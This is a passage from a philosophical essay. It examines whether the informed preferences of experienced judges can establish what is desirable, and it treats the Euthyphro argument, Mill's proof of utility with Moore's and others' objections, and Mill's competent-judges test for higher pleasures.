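# Can the preferences of competent judges show what is desirable? From Mill's proof to learning human values from choices

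## Desired, desirable, and the question from Plato's Euthyphro

Many theories of value rely on an inference from what people prefer to what is worth preferring. The inference seems safest when those people have tried the alternatives and thought about them clearly. John Stuart Mill used a version of it in the nineteenth century to rank pleasures, some economists use another to judge policies by what people choose, and AI developers rely on something close to it when they train an assistant on people's ratings of its answers. The dispute over all three concerns the difference between "desired" and "desirable", which are easy to confuse. The desired is what someone in fact wants, while the desirable, in the sense that matters here, is what is worth wanting, or what someone ought to want.

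Suppose a pollster finds 100 people who have each spent a year singing in a choir and a year of evenings playing a puzzle game on their phones. She asks which they prefer, and 83 name the choir. This establishes only that 83 people said they prefer the choir. She would probably like to conclude that they really do prefer singing, that this preference rests on knowing what both activities are like, and that singing is the better way to spend an evening. Each conclusion goes further than the one before it and needs its own support.

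### Three steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that moral philosophy, decision theory and economics all depend on the notion of preference but analyse it differently, and that nobody has yet produced a single treatment to suit every use. Three kinds need separate names. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chooses. A stated preference is one that she reports when asked, as the singers did. An informed preference, also called an idealised preference, is what she would prefer if she had the relevant knowledge and experience and made no errors of reasoning. An observer can record choices and reports but can't directly observe an informed preference, because it is what a person would want in conditions she may never be in.

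The inference from choice to value has three steps: from choice to preference, from preference to informed preference, and from informed preference to what is desirable. Any one of these steps can fail even if the other two are sound. A poll starts from an answer instead of a choice, but getting from the answer to a preference still takes an inference, because people can misreport what they want, just as they can buy things they don't want.

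A shopper who wants decaffeinated coffee buys the wrong tin by mistake. She knows how both kinds taste and how they affect her sleep, and decaffeinated coffee would be better for her. Her preference is sound, but her purchase doesn't reflect it.

For the second step, Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart. She does not know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. If she proposes, her choice accurately expresses her preference, but she would lose that preference if she clearly understood what she was choosing. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting something good for them. Sobel imagines that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire to try it. His indifference is no evidence that he would not benefit from eating it.

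A man might want, above everything else, to count the cars that pass his window. He has tried friendship, music and useful work, he understands exactly what he is giving up, and his reasoning has no flaws. His choices also match his preference. Most people would still say that what he wants most is nearly worthless. Nobody disputes that the shopper made a mistake over the coffee, but some philosophers would dispute that this man has made one. They would say that if he wants to count cars even when fully informed, then doing so is good for him, and the rest of us are only reporting our own tastes.

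Henry Sidgwick, in a passage that Sobel quotes, proposed to use "desirable" for what a person would desire if he had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. He added that he did not necessarily mean what ought to be desired. On Sidgwick's usage, the car counter's evenings are desirable and the third step follows by definition. But someone who doubts that counting cars is worth wanting can accept this definition and still doubt it, so the useful sense of "desirable" is the stronger one, what ought to be desired.

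### Socrates' argument

The oldest careful treatment of the third step concerns gods and appears in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, which the Perseus digital library carries in English translation. As the dialogue opens, Euthyphro is on his way to prosecute his own father over the death of a servant. The servant had killed someone, and the father tied him up and he died in his bonds. Euthyphro is certain that the prosecution is pious ("holy", in some translations), so Socrates asks him what piety is.

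Euthyphro answers that the pious is whatever is dear to the gods. Socrates objects that the gods quarrel. People settle disagreements about numbers by doing the arithmetic, and disagreements about size or weight by measuring or weighing. The disagreements that make them enemies are about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, good and bad, and if the gods fight at all, they presumably fight about these. The same act may then please Zeus and offend Cronus, which would make it both pious and impious. Euthyphro accepts the amendment that the pious is what all the gods love.

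The gods are now unanimous, so the obvious objection no longer applies. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro does not understand the question, and Socrates responds with an argument in roughly six steps (sections 10a to 11b in the standard numbering).

1. Carrying differs from being carried, seeing from being seen, and loving from being loved.
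2. Something is a carried thing because someone carries it. Nobody carries it because it is a carried thing.
3. Love works the same way. A thing is god-loved because the gods love it, and they do not love it because it is god-loved.
4. Euthyphro agrees that the gods love pious things because those things are pious, and that the things are not pious because the gods love them.
5. Suppose that being pious and being god-loved were the same. Then "god-loved" could replace "pious" in move 4, and the gods would love god-loved things because they are god-loved, which move 3 rules out. Likewise "pious" could replace "god-loved" in move 3, and pious things would be pious because the gods love them, which Euthyphro has just denied.
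6. So the two are different. Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to pious things, namely that the gods love them, and has yet to say what piety is.

The weak point seems to be the word "because". S. Marc Cohen, in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*, argues that Socrates uses it in two senses. When the gods love something because it is pious, "because" introduces their reason for loving it. When a thing is god-loved because the gods love it, "because" introduces the condition under which the label "god-loved" applies, not anyone's reason. An argument that switched between these senses would be worthless, but Cohen argues that Socrates never does this, since each of the two substitutions in move 5 keeps to a single sense.

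Cohen also thinks that only the first substitution is needed. The gods may love a thing because it is pious, but not because they love it, since that is no reason at all. He compares this to a man who, when a friend asks why he loves a woman who mistreats him, answers "Just because I do", and so declines to give a reason. If "pious" simply meant "god-loved", a thing's piety would likewise give the gods no reason to love it.

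This argument proves less than its reputation suggests. It leaves open that the gods love all and only pious things, and Socrates says at the end that he will not quarrel about whether they love the pious. It also does not show that piety could never consist in being loved. Cohen reads the conclusion as conditional: piety cannot be defined as what the gods love *if* they love it because it is pious. If they have some other reason (say, that pious acts repay a debt), a definition of piety ought to mention that reason and can leave out the love.

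Euthyphro can escape by saying that the gods love what they love for no reason. But he consults the gods because he thinks they are wiser than he is, and if their love does not depend on their wisdom, it is hard to see why he should consult them. Cohen generalises the point beyond religion. If an authority's judgement about whether a concept applies is decisive and rests on reasons, the concept cannot be defined as whatever the authority judges it to cover.

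Philosophers often cite the passage as "the Euthyphro dilemma", a supposedly fatal objection to basing morality on God's commands. Chappell (2010), in *Euthyphro's "Dilemma", Socrates' Daimonion, and Plato's God*, objects that the passage is about what gods love and what is pious, not about what God wills or goodness in general. Socrates also leaves Euthyphro a perfectly acceptable option, that the gods love the pious because it is pious, whereas a true dilemma has no acceptable option. On Chappell's account, the passage does show that someone who knows only that the gods love a thing still needs to know why they love it. This section relies only on that more modest lesson.

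### Judges in place of gods

The Euthyphro argument also applies to the choir poll, where the question is whether the 83 prefer singing because it is better, or whether it is better because they prefer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* applies the same question to Mill's competent judges, people acquainted with two pleasures and able to enjoy each, and suggests thinking of them as "demi-gods". It calls the two possible answers evidential and constitutive. On the evidential reading, the judges' preference is a fallible sign of a value that does not depend on it. On the constitutive reading, their preference makes the thing valuable.

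Socrates' argument supports the evidential reading, and rules out the constitutive one, only where judges prefer something because they think it better. Suppose the singers say that they prefer the choir because it is a better use of an evening. If "better" just meant "preferred by people like them", their reason would be circular. But many preferences don't rest on a judgement of this kind. A singer may prefer the choir because she likes the sound and the company, without considering whether it is better than the alternatives. Her reasons are not circular, and a defender of the constitutive reading can say that they explain her preference, and that her preference makes the choir good for her. Cohen's principle does not exclude this, because it applies to authorities who *judge* that a concept applies, and she merely likes one thing more than another.

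Each reading has a difficulty. Someone who holds the evidential reading must give a reason to trust the judges. We trust a thermometer because we can check it against other thermometers and against boiling water, but Socrates could name no procedure like arithmetic or weighing that would settle disputes about value. The pollster cannot calibrate her judges without an independent measure of how good choirs are, and if she had one, she would not need the judges. She can probably offer only partial reasons to trust them. Experience removes one known source of error, and agreement among people who have little else in common makes a shared quirk less likely. Her own sample shows the limits of these reasons, because everyone in it stayed in a choir for a year, so the people who hated it by the third week were never asked. A year of singing may also create the taste for singing, as a year of the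 game may create the taste for the game.

A rough test of whether someone is using the judges as evidence is to ask what she would have concluded if the result had been reversed, with 83 for the phone game. If she took the original result as proof that singing is better, but would have concluded from the reversed one only that the sample was odd, she wasn't relying much on the judges. Some asymmetry is reasonable, since a surprising thermometer reading is also a reason to check the thermometer. But if no result could have changed her confidence that singing is better, she wasn't using the poll as evidence.

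The constitutive reading needs no calibration, because on that reading the preference cannot be mistaken. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, observes that philosophers who take facts about value to consist in our responses rarely let all our actual responses count. They privilege some, typically informed ones, and the example of the sweetheart shows why. But they still have to explain why those responses have authority when others do not.

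David Enoch presses this point with an example that Sobel reports at length. It makes sense to charge a watch's batteries because the watch is supposed to track a time that does not depend on it. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, it makes sense to inform a judge if her preference is only evidence of an independent truth about value. If her preference makes things valuable, Enoch asks, why inform her first? He concludes that constitutive theorists must choose between actual desires, which are plainly a bad guide to anyone's good, and informed ones, which they have no principled reason to prefer. He exempts theorists who admit that they are revising our ordinary thinking about value rather than describing it.

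Sobel answers with the example of an ice cream taste test. To find out which flavour someone likes best, careful testers cleanse her palate between samples, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They can do this without any view about which flavour ought to win, and can even run the test double-blind. The procedure does have to get an independent fact right, but that fact is what each flavour is like to eat. On Sobel's account, information plays the same part in wanting generally. Someone who wants a thing under a false picture of it does not, in a sense, want *that thing*, so grounding a person's good in her desires is itself a reason to look at her informed ones. He adds that anyone who wanted to rig the theory to give approved answers would be unlikely to choose this standard, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

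This seems a good reply to the charge that the appeal to informed preference is arbitrary, but it supports less than a constitutive theorist might hope. It explains why informed desires are the ones to use if desires ground value, but Sobel himself says that the ice cream case is no argument that they do. The car counter's picture of his evenings is already as accurate as anyone could require. Also, in the ice cream case the taster finds out what she herself likes, and on Sobel's theory her informed desires settle what is good for her. But if preference is what makes singing good, the 83 singers' preference makes it good for them, and the 17 who prefer the phone game have an equally good claim about their own evenings. The pollster needs a further premise to tell a stranger that she would do better in a choir, either that the stranger would respond as the singers do or that the singers have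 noticed something about choirs that is true whoever is singing.

Some philosophers give neither the preference nor the value priority, much as Chappell suggests theists can give neither God nor goodness priority. Similarly, nobody asks whether a triangle has equal angles because it has equal sides or the other way round.

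## Mill's argument from what people desire to what is desirable

In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill tries to argue from what people desire to what is desirable in a single paragraph. His larger aim is to show that happiness, by which he means pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end, that is, for its own sake. The paragraph has been harshly criticized. One early critic, J. S. Mackenzie, thought it would be hard to collect so many fallacies in so short a space.

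Mill concedes that we can't prove ultimate ends to be good in the way we prove that other things are. We can prove that medicine is good by showing that it leads to health, but we can't prove in the same way that health is good. The first premises of our knowledge can't be proved that way either, but for those we can appeal directly to our senses and inner consciousness. Mill asks whether we can make a similar appeal for ultimate ends, and then argues as follows.

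1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people actually see it.
2. The only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it.
3. In the same way, the "sole evidence" that anything is desirable is that people actually desire it.
4. Each person desires his own happiness, so far as he believes he can attain it.
5. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
6. So the general happiness is a good to the aggregate of all persons.

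At this point Mill claims only that happiness is one of the things desirable as ends. In the rest of the chapter he argues that people desire nothing else as an end. This seems false, since some people want virtue or money for its own sake. Mill agrees that they do. He says money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and we want it for what it buys. But a miser comes to want the money itself, and having it becomes part of what he counts as his happiness. Mill's argument relies on the psychological claim that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for one mental fact, which he thinks careful self-observation will confirm. He adds that thinking of a thing as pleasant and thinking of it as desirable are also the same.

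### Moore's objection

In "Hedonism", the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) objected that Mill's comparison with sight confuses two meanings of "-able". "Visible" means that a thing can be seen, but "desirable" means that it ought to be desired or deserves to be, just as the detestable is what ought to be detested and the damnable is what deserves damnation. If someone sees a ship, it follows that the ship is visible, but if someone wants a drink, it follows only that people can want one, not that they should.

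Moore supports this with examples from ordinary speech. The Prayer Book's phrase "good desires" isn't a tautology, because there are bad desires too. Mill himself mentions a "better and nobler object of desire", which makes little sense if a thing is good simply because people want it. Elsewhere, Mill complains that his critics confuse the rule of action with the motive for it. Moore points out that if the desired were automatically the good, a person's motive would automatically be the right rule for him, so the critics would have made no mistake.

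He also charges Mill more broadly with committing "the naturalistic fallacy", a term he explains in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of the same book. Moore holds that goodness is simple, so it can't be defined by listing its parts, and he compares it to yellow. Certain vibrations of light accompany yellow, but they are not what we mean by the word, and nobody would have looked for them without first noticing the colour. All good things may likewise share some further property, such as being desired, and part of the work of ethics is to find such properties. The mistake is to suppose that the further property *is* goodness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore applied the label to any view that denies that goodness is simple and unanalysable.

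Moore tests a proposed definition of "good" by finding something that fits it and asking whether that thing is good. Suppose "good" means "what we desire to desire", and suppose that A fits. We can still intelligibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire A. If the definition were correct, that would be the question whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A, but it plainly isn't. Moore allows that everything we desire to desire might in fact be good. But we understand someone who doubts it, and Moore takes this to show that "good" and "what we desire to desire" are different notions.

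*Mill's Utilitarianism* (1985), an introductory essay to a volume of Mill's *Collected Works*, argues that the wider charge doesn't fit Mill, because he never says that "desirable" means "desired". He says that desire is evidence of desirability, just as he says that seeing a thing proves it visible without claiming that "visible" means "seen". This is mostly right, though Mill was less careful than the essay suggests. In *Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2000), Elijah Millgram quotes a footnote in which Mill asks what the principle of utility is, if not that "happiness" and "desirable" are synonymous. This leaves Mill at least open to the suspicion that his conclusion rests on a definition.

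Clearing Mill of a bad definition doesn't save his argument, because the objection about "ought" depends only on the observation that people want things they ought not to want, and not on a theory of goodness. The introductory essay points out that Mill agreed with this observation. His essay "Nature" argues against inferring what ought to be from what is, and he thought that many human propensities should be rooted out.

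Some defenders accept that the paragraph is about what people *can* desire and argue that this is enough for Mill's conclusion. James Seth (1908), in *The Alleged Fallacies in Mill's "Utilitarianism"*, reads Mill as assuming that we ought to desire only what we are able to desire. If pleasure is the only thing we are able to desire, then there is nothing else we ought to desire. This argument is valid, but Mill's evidence concerns what people do desire, and the fact that nobody desires a thing does not show that nobody could. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, adds that even if the argument worked, it would support happiness only by eliminating the alternatives, and Mill would have given no positive reason to think happiness good. This reading also does not fit the order of the text, because Mill says that happiness is a good before he tries to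 rule out anything else.

Henry Sidgwick attacked a different step in the argument, from each person's happiness to the general happiness. His objection in *Methods of Ethics* stands even if we grant that whatever people desire is desirable. Each person desires his own share of the general happiness. Adding these desires together does not give anyone a desire for the whole, and Mill would hardly say that a group can have a desire that none of its members has. So by Mill's own rule about evidence, there is still no evidence that the general happiness is desirable. Sidgwick thought that only a separate moral intuition could fill this gap. He called it Rational Benevolence, which is roughly the principle that another person's good matters as much as one's own. Seth replies that Mill claims only that the general happiness is a good "to the aggregate", not to each member. This reading removes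 the logical error, but Mill's paragraph then gives an individual no reason to promote other people's happiness, which utilitarianism requires him to do.

### Desire as a way of seeing things as good

The most promising defence leaves the pun alone and looks at what desiring something involves. On an old view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, whatever we desire appears good to us in some way. Philosophers call this the guise of the good. Sayre-McCord attributes it to Mill, and Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, collects the suggestions of several commentators into one argument:

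1. If someone desires a thing, it appears desirable to her.
2. The way things appear is normally defeasible evidence of how they are, meaning evidence that other facts can outweigh or undermine.
3. So someone who desires a thing has defeasible evidence that it is desirable.
4. Each person desires his own happiness as an end.
5. So each person has defeasible evidence that his own happiness is desirable as an end.

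Sayre-McCord compares this to seeing something as red. If a wall looks red to someone, she has some reason to believe it is red, even if she later finds that the lamp had a red bulb. On this account, Moore's remarks about "can" and "ought" are beside the point, because Mill's argument doesn't start from what people can desire. Nor does it derive a value from a psychological fact alone. The viewer relies on the content of her experience, that the wall looks red, and not on the fact that she had the experience. Likewise, a person who desires something relies on its looking good to her, which is already evaluative.

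But Mill explicitly compares "desirable" with "visible", not "red". Taken literally, the argument would be that I see the ship, so it appears visible, so it is visible. As Orsi admits, seeing a ship isn't a matter of its appearing visible. He suggests that calling a thing visible means there is really something there to see. On this reading, Mill moves from what appears to the eye to what is real, and likewise from what appears valuable to what is valuable. That argument is coherent, but a reader who didn't already have it in mind would probably not find it in Mill's paragraph.

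Mill never states the guise of the good outright, but there is better support for it later in the chapter, where his two equations come close to entailing it. If desiring a thing is finding it pleasant, and finding it pleasant is thinking of it as desirable, then we think of whatever we desire as desirable. Orsi thinks that the first equation overstates Mill's considered view. Mill wrote, in notes to a book by his father, James Mill, that desire also includes a push towards action, which helps explain why an unsatisfied desire hurts when a mere idea of pleasure would not. So Orsi weakens the equation to the claim that if we desire a thing for its own sake, we find it pleasant, and the conclusion still follows.

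Mill says that people sometimes choose a pleasure they themselves rank lower, so "thinking of it as desirable" can't mean judging that it is desirable. On Orsi's account, the lower pleasure strikes them as more attractive at that moment even though they judge otherwise, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. If the guise of the good is true, then when the singer in the choir poll simply likes the sound and the company, her liking is already an appearance of value. It can serve as evidence even if she doesn't judge that singing is better. But this doesn't show that there is any independent value for the appearance to be evidence of.

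Orsi concedes two limits. First, the argument is not conclusive, because there may be counterevidence. In his reconstruction, Mill himself ends up correcting the way desire makes things appear, since the last part of the proof implies that my own happiness is not desirable for its own sake merely because it is mine. The second limit concerns Mill's claim that desire is the "sole" evidence of what is desirable. Orsi imagines that nobody has any aversion to destroying trees for fun, and asks whether there could then be no other evidence that it is undesirable. He leaves the question open, but it is hard to believe that there could be none. Yet Mill can't easily give up the word "sole", because if desire is only one kind of evidence among several, something nobody has yet thought to want could be desirable even if he proved that people desire nothing but happiness.

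In a footnote, Orsi adds a further restriction, that a desire gives evidence only to the person who has it. This seems to me at least as important for anyone who wants to learn about value from other people's preferences. If your desire for your happiness gave me evidence that your happiness is desirable, he says, Mill would not need the final move to the general happiness. By contrast, if you tell me that a wall looks red to you, I have some reason to think it is red. Your desire could inform me in the same way only if it showed you a value that exists for me too, and the argument does not establish that.

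Sayre-McCord calls his paper a "more than half-hearted" defence. He thinks Mill's reasoning is respectable but doesn't accept his psychology, in particular the claim that we can desire things only in proportion to how pleasant we find the idea of them. He can't see why Mill thought the evidence would support this claim.

### Urges that present nothing as good

The guise of the good is a claim about all desires, so a single desire that presents its object as bad, or as neither good nor bad, would refute it. Mill himself described some possible counterexamples. People looking over a precipice sometimes feel a strong impulse to throw themselves off. Others are so horrified by some crime that they commit it when circumstances bring the idea vividly to mind, and afterwards can give no motive except that the thought struck them. Mill called this the influence of a "fixed idea", which makes people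 seek what they fear. If these are desires, the first premise is false, and some people apparently desire their own unhappiness as an end.

Orsi has two replies. First, the person on the cliff is still averse to falling, so the fall does appear bad to her, but the fixed idea overpowers her aversion. Second, Mill calls the pull an impulse and a "fascinating influence", never a desire or a motive. Orsi concludes that fixed ideas bypass our desires rather than being strange examples of them.

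Habit is a harder case, because Mill says in *A System of Logic* that we may go on desiring an action, and doing it, after we have stopped finding any pleasure in it. Orsi considers someone who keeps playing a sport that has become entirely joyless, and someone who stays in a job that gives him no pleasure. He first suggests that the thought of quitting may still be painful, so continuing still looks better than quitting. But he suspects that this is a quibble, and is willing to concede that some habitual desires present nothing as good. He thinks the concession does little harm. Someone acting purely from habit does the thing because she is used to doing it, and we say that she "desires" it only because she does it on purpose, so the desire doesn't explain her action. Orsi calls such desires "logical shadows", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher E. J. Bond.

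This is persuasive as an interpretation of Mill, but it has a drawback as a defence of the inference from desire to value, because it protects the premise partly by refusing to count the exceptions as desires, or as full ones. Suppose a man picks up his phone forty times in an evening. If he wants to see what is on it, then on Orsi's account the phone appears good to him and he has a little evidence that looking at it is worthwhile. If he does it from joyless habit, he may have no such evidence. The two cases can look the same to an observer, and possibly to the man himself. So the more closely we tie desire to an appearance of value, the harder it is to infer a desire from a choice. Orsi also notes that other philosophers, among them Michael Stocker and Kieran Setiya, have seriously criticised the general idea that acting for a reason requires seeing some good in what one does. He doesn't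 try to answer them, since his question is what Mill believed.

### Where the chain of reasons stops

Millgram reads the paragraph differently. He attributes to Mill the view that all practical reasoning consists in finding means to ends, which philosophers call instrumentalism. Suppose a woman sets an alarm to catch a train to choir practice, where she wants to sing. We can ask whether the train is desirable as well as desired, since it may be the wrong train. But if she wants to sing for its own sake, there is no further end to measure singing against, and Millgram argues that "desirable" can then only mean "desired". The chain of ends has to stop at something the person simply wants, because Mill rejects both infinite and circular justifications.

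Millgram then reads "visible" as a pilot uses it when he reports that the target is visible. The pilot means that he sees it, not that someone could see it under suitable conditions, and if you ask him to prove this he can only repeat that he does. Desire at the end of the chain works the same way. Since Mill also uses "happiness" for whatever a person wants for its own sake, the claim that each person desires his own happiness and the conclusion that each person's happiness is desirable for him both mean that people desire what they desire. The inference has the form "p, so p", which is valid.

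On Millgram's reading, Mill published a tautology to remind his readers of something they already accepted. Millgram also uses this reading to explain why Mill declined to call the argument a proof. In *A System of Logic*, Mill holds that a real proof must reach a conclusion that goes beyond its premises, which a deductively valid argument never does. Millgram therefore thinks Mill withheld the word because the argument is valid, whereas commentators usually take Mill to be warning that the reasoning is loose.

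Mill's own descriptions of his argument don't seem to fit Millgram's reading. He calls desire "evidence", and a statement is not evidence for itself. He also says that whether people desire only happiness is a question of fact, to be settled by observation. Millgram acknowledges the second difficulty. Sayre-McCord thinks it fairly clear that Mill neither equated the desired with the desirable nor meant his psychology to be true by definition. The remark about synonyms does support Millgram's reading, though. I suspect that no reading fits every sentence Mill wrote on the subject, but the word "evidence" is in the disputed paragraph itself, which seems a good reason to prefer the reading of Sayre-McCord and Orsi.

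If Millgram is right, Mill's argument depends entirely on instrumentalism, because a tautology can't support anything by itself. If some practical reasoning can start from the fact that I made a promise, whether or not I want to keep it, then a chain of reasons can end in something other than a desire, and desire is no longer the test of what is desirable. Instrumentalists also have a reason to accept the constitutive reading. If knowing that a thing is good gives a person no reason to pursue it unless she already has a suitable desire, it is natural to suppose that the good is built out of desires. Millgram thinks that instrumentalism, as Mill held it, is incoherent. He also reports Candace Vogler's observation that Mill, looking back on his youthful breakdown in his *Autobiography*, argued that a consistent instrumentalist ought to find life unlivable.

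The readings differ on what Mill's argument shows about the man who wants above everything to count passing cars. On Seth's, it shows only that a person can want this, which nobody doubted. On Millgram's, if the man's reasons really do stop at counting cars, then his evenings are desirable in the only sense still available, and there is nothing further to settle when Moore asks whether they are *good*. But this tells us nothing new about car counting, and it gives no argument to someone who thinks that some reasons don't begin in desire. On the reading of Sayre-McCord and Orsi, the man's desire gives him some evidence that his evenings are well spent, but gives his neighbours none. Moore's question is still worth asking on this reading, because what appears good to the man may not be. How he came to have the desire also matters, since a desire formed in ignorance of the alternatives would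 presumably be weaker evidence than one that had survived trying them.

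## Mill's appeal to people who have experienced both pleasures

Mill gives more weight to preferences that people still hold after trying the alternatives. In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, two chapters before the proof, he answers critics who thought a philosophy of pleasure was fit only for pigs. Earlier utilitarians had replied that mental pleasures last longer, cost less and are safer than bodily ones. Mill accepts this reply but thinks utilitarians can also hold that some kinds of pleasure are better in themselves.

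Crisp (1997), in *Mill on Utilitarianism*, illustrates the difference between the quantity and quality of pleasure with an angel who offers you one of two lives. You can be the composer Joseph Haydn and die at seventy-seven, or you can be an oyster, whose whole experience is a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The angel will make the oyster's life as long as you like. If only the intensity and duration of pleasure matter, as the earlier utilitarian Jeremy Bentham held, then some length of oyster life is better than Haydn's. Mill denies this, so he needs a way to establish that Haydn's pleasures are better in quality. He proposes to rely on the preferences of people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure.

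### The test

Mill states two conditions, and the second is much more demanding.

1. One pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all who have experienced both give it "a decided preference", leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it.
2. One pleasure is so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters if people "competently acquainted" with both prefer it even though they know it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other that their nature is capable of.

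Over the next few pages, Mill adds to the judges' qualifications. They must be equally acquainted with both pleasures and equally capable of appreciating and enjoying them. Someone whose only experience of opera was sitting through one with a headache doesn't qualify. The judges should also have the habit of observing themselves.

Mill never defines "decided preference". The context suggests that he means a preference held "knowingly and calmly" for the pleasure itself, apart from its consequences and moral merits. Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, reads the second condition as explaining the phrase, so that someone decidedly prefers opera only if she would choose it over any amount of the alternative. The text allows this reading but doesn't require it, because Mill uses the phrase in the first condition and mentions the refusal to trade only in the second.

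Mill says that if the judges disagree, we must accept the majority's verdict as final, because there is nobody else to ask. To find out which of two pains is sharper, we can only consult people who have felt both. We already depend on such testimony for the quantity of pleasure and pain, so he sees no special objection to depending on it for quality.

Mill calls it "an unquestionable fact" that qualified judges markedly prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties (intellect, feeling, imagination and the moral sentiments). He says no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if he believed the fool to be more satisfied, and he attributes this mainly to a sense of dignity. He adds that a fool or a pig who disagrees has experienced only the lower pleasures.

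The appeal to people who have experienced both pleasures is much older than Mill. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, finds a close parallel in the ninth book of Plato's *Republic*, where philosophers are the authority on which life is pleasantest because only they have experienced every kind of pleasure. Aristotle repeatedly says that the truly pleasant things are those that seem so to the wise and good. Mill does not list goodness among a judge's qualifications, although Gibbs thinks he had wise and good people in mind. Mill had already drafted the test in his diary in 1854, including the example of Socrates and the pig.

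### The choices Mill does not count

Mill knew that people familiar with both kinds of pleasure often choose the lower one. He gives two explanations. Some people choose the nearer good from "infirmity of character", though they know it is less valuable. This also happens when both pleasures are bodily, as when people ruin their health by overindulging though they know that health is the greater good. Others begin with youthful enthusiasm for everything noble and sink into indolence. Mill does not believe that these people ever chose the lower pleasures over the higher. He compares the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies without nourishment, and thinks they lost it through work and company that did not sustain it. They now pursue the lower pleasures because these are the only ones they can get or the only ones they can still enjoy.

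Hauskeller objects that Mill contradicts himself, first saying that people knowingly choose the worse and then denying that they choose it voluntarily. But the two explanations seem to cover different people. The first fits a man who enjoys poetry but watches television tonight because he is lazy, so that his choice doesn't match his preference. The second fits someone who hasn't been able to enjoy a poem for twenty years. He may be choosing exactly what he prefers, but he is no longer a qualified judge. Mill also sets aside a third group, people so unhappy that they would exchange their lives for almost any other.

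Mill's test therefore does not measure revealed preference, because a record of the judges' choices would include many that he refuses to count. He has to say that anyone who chooses a pleasure out of weakness actually prefers the other one. Hauskeller finds this an odd thing to say about someone who is entirely free to choose between the two, but Mill is surely right that people sometimes choose against their own preference.

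Mill then has to find out what the judges prefer in some other way, and the obvious one is to ask them. But people asked whether they prefer Mozart to beer may give the answer that makes them look better. Mill rules out preferences that come from a sense of moral obligation, but he doesn't explain how an interviewer could recognise one. The judges' habit of self-observation may help a little, since it at least makes them less likely to deceive themselves.

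### What a poll of the experienced can establish

Suppose that an interviewer overcomes all this. She finds people who know both opera and beer, who still enjoy both, and who honestly report what they calmly prefer. Nearly all of them prefer opera. Her evidence then supports this argument:

1. These people are fully acquainted with opera and beer.
2. Nearly all of them prefer opera.
3. So opera is more worth having.

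The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which describe a group of people and what they like. Someone can accept both premises and still doubt that what this group likes is better. dbifford (1999), in *Judgments of Intrinsic Value in Mill's Utilitarianism*, makes this objection by imagining a world in which the informed majority, having tried poetry and wine, choose wine. Such a world is logically possible. If the argument is good in our world, it is equally good in that one, where it would show that wine is worth more than poetry. The essay concludes that we aren't justified in inferring what is intrinsically valuable from what the majority desire.

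Even if the people on the panel were better informed, the second premise would still state only what they prefer. The interviewer needs a further premise that connects their preference with value, and the evidential and constitutive readings each provide one.

Mill says in chapter 4 that desiring a thing is the same as finding it pleasant. For a hedonist, this might link preference to value, since people who desire opera more must find it more pleasant. But D. D. Raphael, in an argument that Gibbs reports, objected that this view removes Mill's distinction between quality and quantity. If preferring something means desiring it more strongly, then the judges prefer whatever gives them more pleasure, and "more pleasant" looks like a difference of quantity. Gibbs answers that for Mill the value of a pleasure can vary by degrees without being an amount of anything, as gold is more valuable than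 silver weight for weight. He calls the claim intelligible, "even if unconvincing".

### Judges as detectors

Crisp reads Mill as treating the judges' preference as evidence that a pleasure is higher. He starts from the comparison with intensity, where an experienced person calls a pain sharp because it is sharp. Since Mill treats judgements of quality in the same way, we should assume that a pleasure isn't higher merely because the judges say so. The judges can therefore be mistaken. Crisp thinks Mill implicitly accepts this when he settles for "almost all" of the judges and allows them to disagree. The majority's verdict, like a supreme court's ruling, can't be appealed but may still be wrong.

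This answers Hauskeller's question of how competent judges can disagree once Mill has removed the incompetent ones. Mill requires judges to have experience and the capacity for enjoyment, not to be right every time. Two people can meet both requirements and still reach different verdicts, just as two good proofreaders can miss different errors.

Hauskeller's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Mill never says what his judges have noticed about the higher pleasures. "Quality" seems to be only a name for whatever it is. If you know nothing about cars, you might sensibly buy the model your local dealer drives. But you would assume that he chose it because it is the better car, and that he, unlike Mill, could say what makes it better, such as its speed, handling or durability.

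Crisp replies that every theory of value has to leave something unexplained. Bentham took it as a brute fact that more intense pleasures are better, and Mill can take it as a brute fact that the nature of some pleasures makes them better. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill’s Qualitative Hedonism*, instead draws on Mill's remarks about dignity. People who prefer poetry to childish games may think that poetry is nobler and the games are beneath them, without finding that poetry gives them more pleasure.

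But it is hard to see why nobility should make something better *as a pleasure*. Hauskeller concludes that Mill was not a hedonist at heart. Crisp defends Mill's consistency but asks why nobility, if it can make an enjoyable experience more valuable, can't also add value to an experience that nobody enjoys. Mill has to deny that it can, because he holds that only pleasure makes things good. So it is easiest to say what the judges detect if one gives up Mill's theory of what is good.

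### Judges as the source of value

The text also gives some support to the constitutive reading. Mill asks what *makes* one pleasure more valuable than another, and answers by describing whom to consult and what they prefer. Saunders reports that Millgram takes this literally, as saying that the judges' verdict makes some pleasures better. Saunders himself prefers the evidential reading, and thinks that Mill's words "determining" and "deciding" fit either one.

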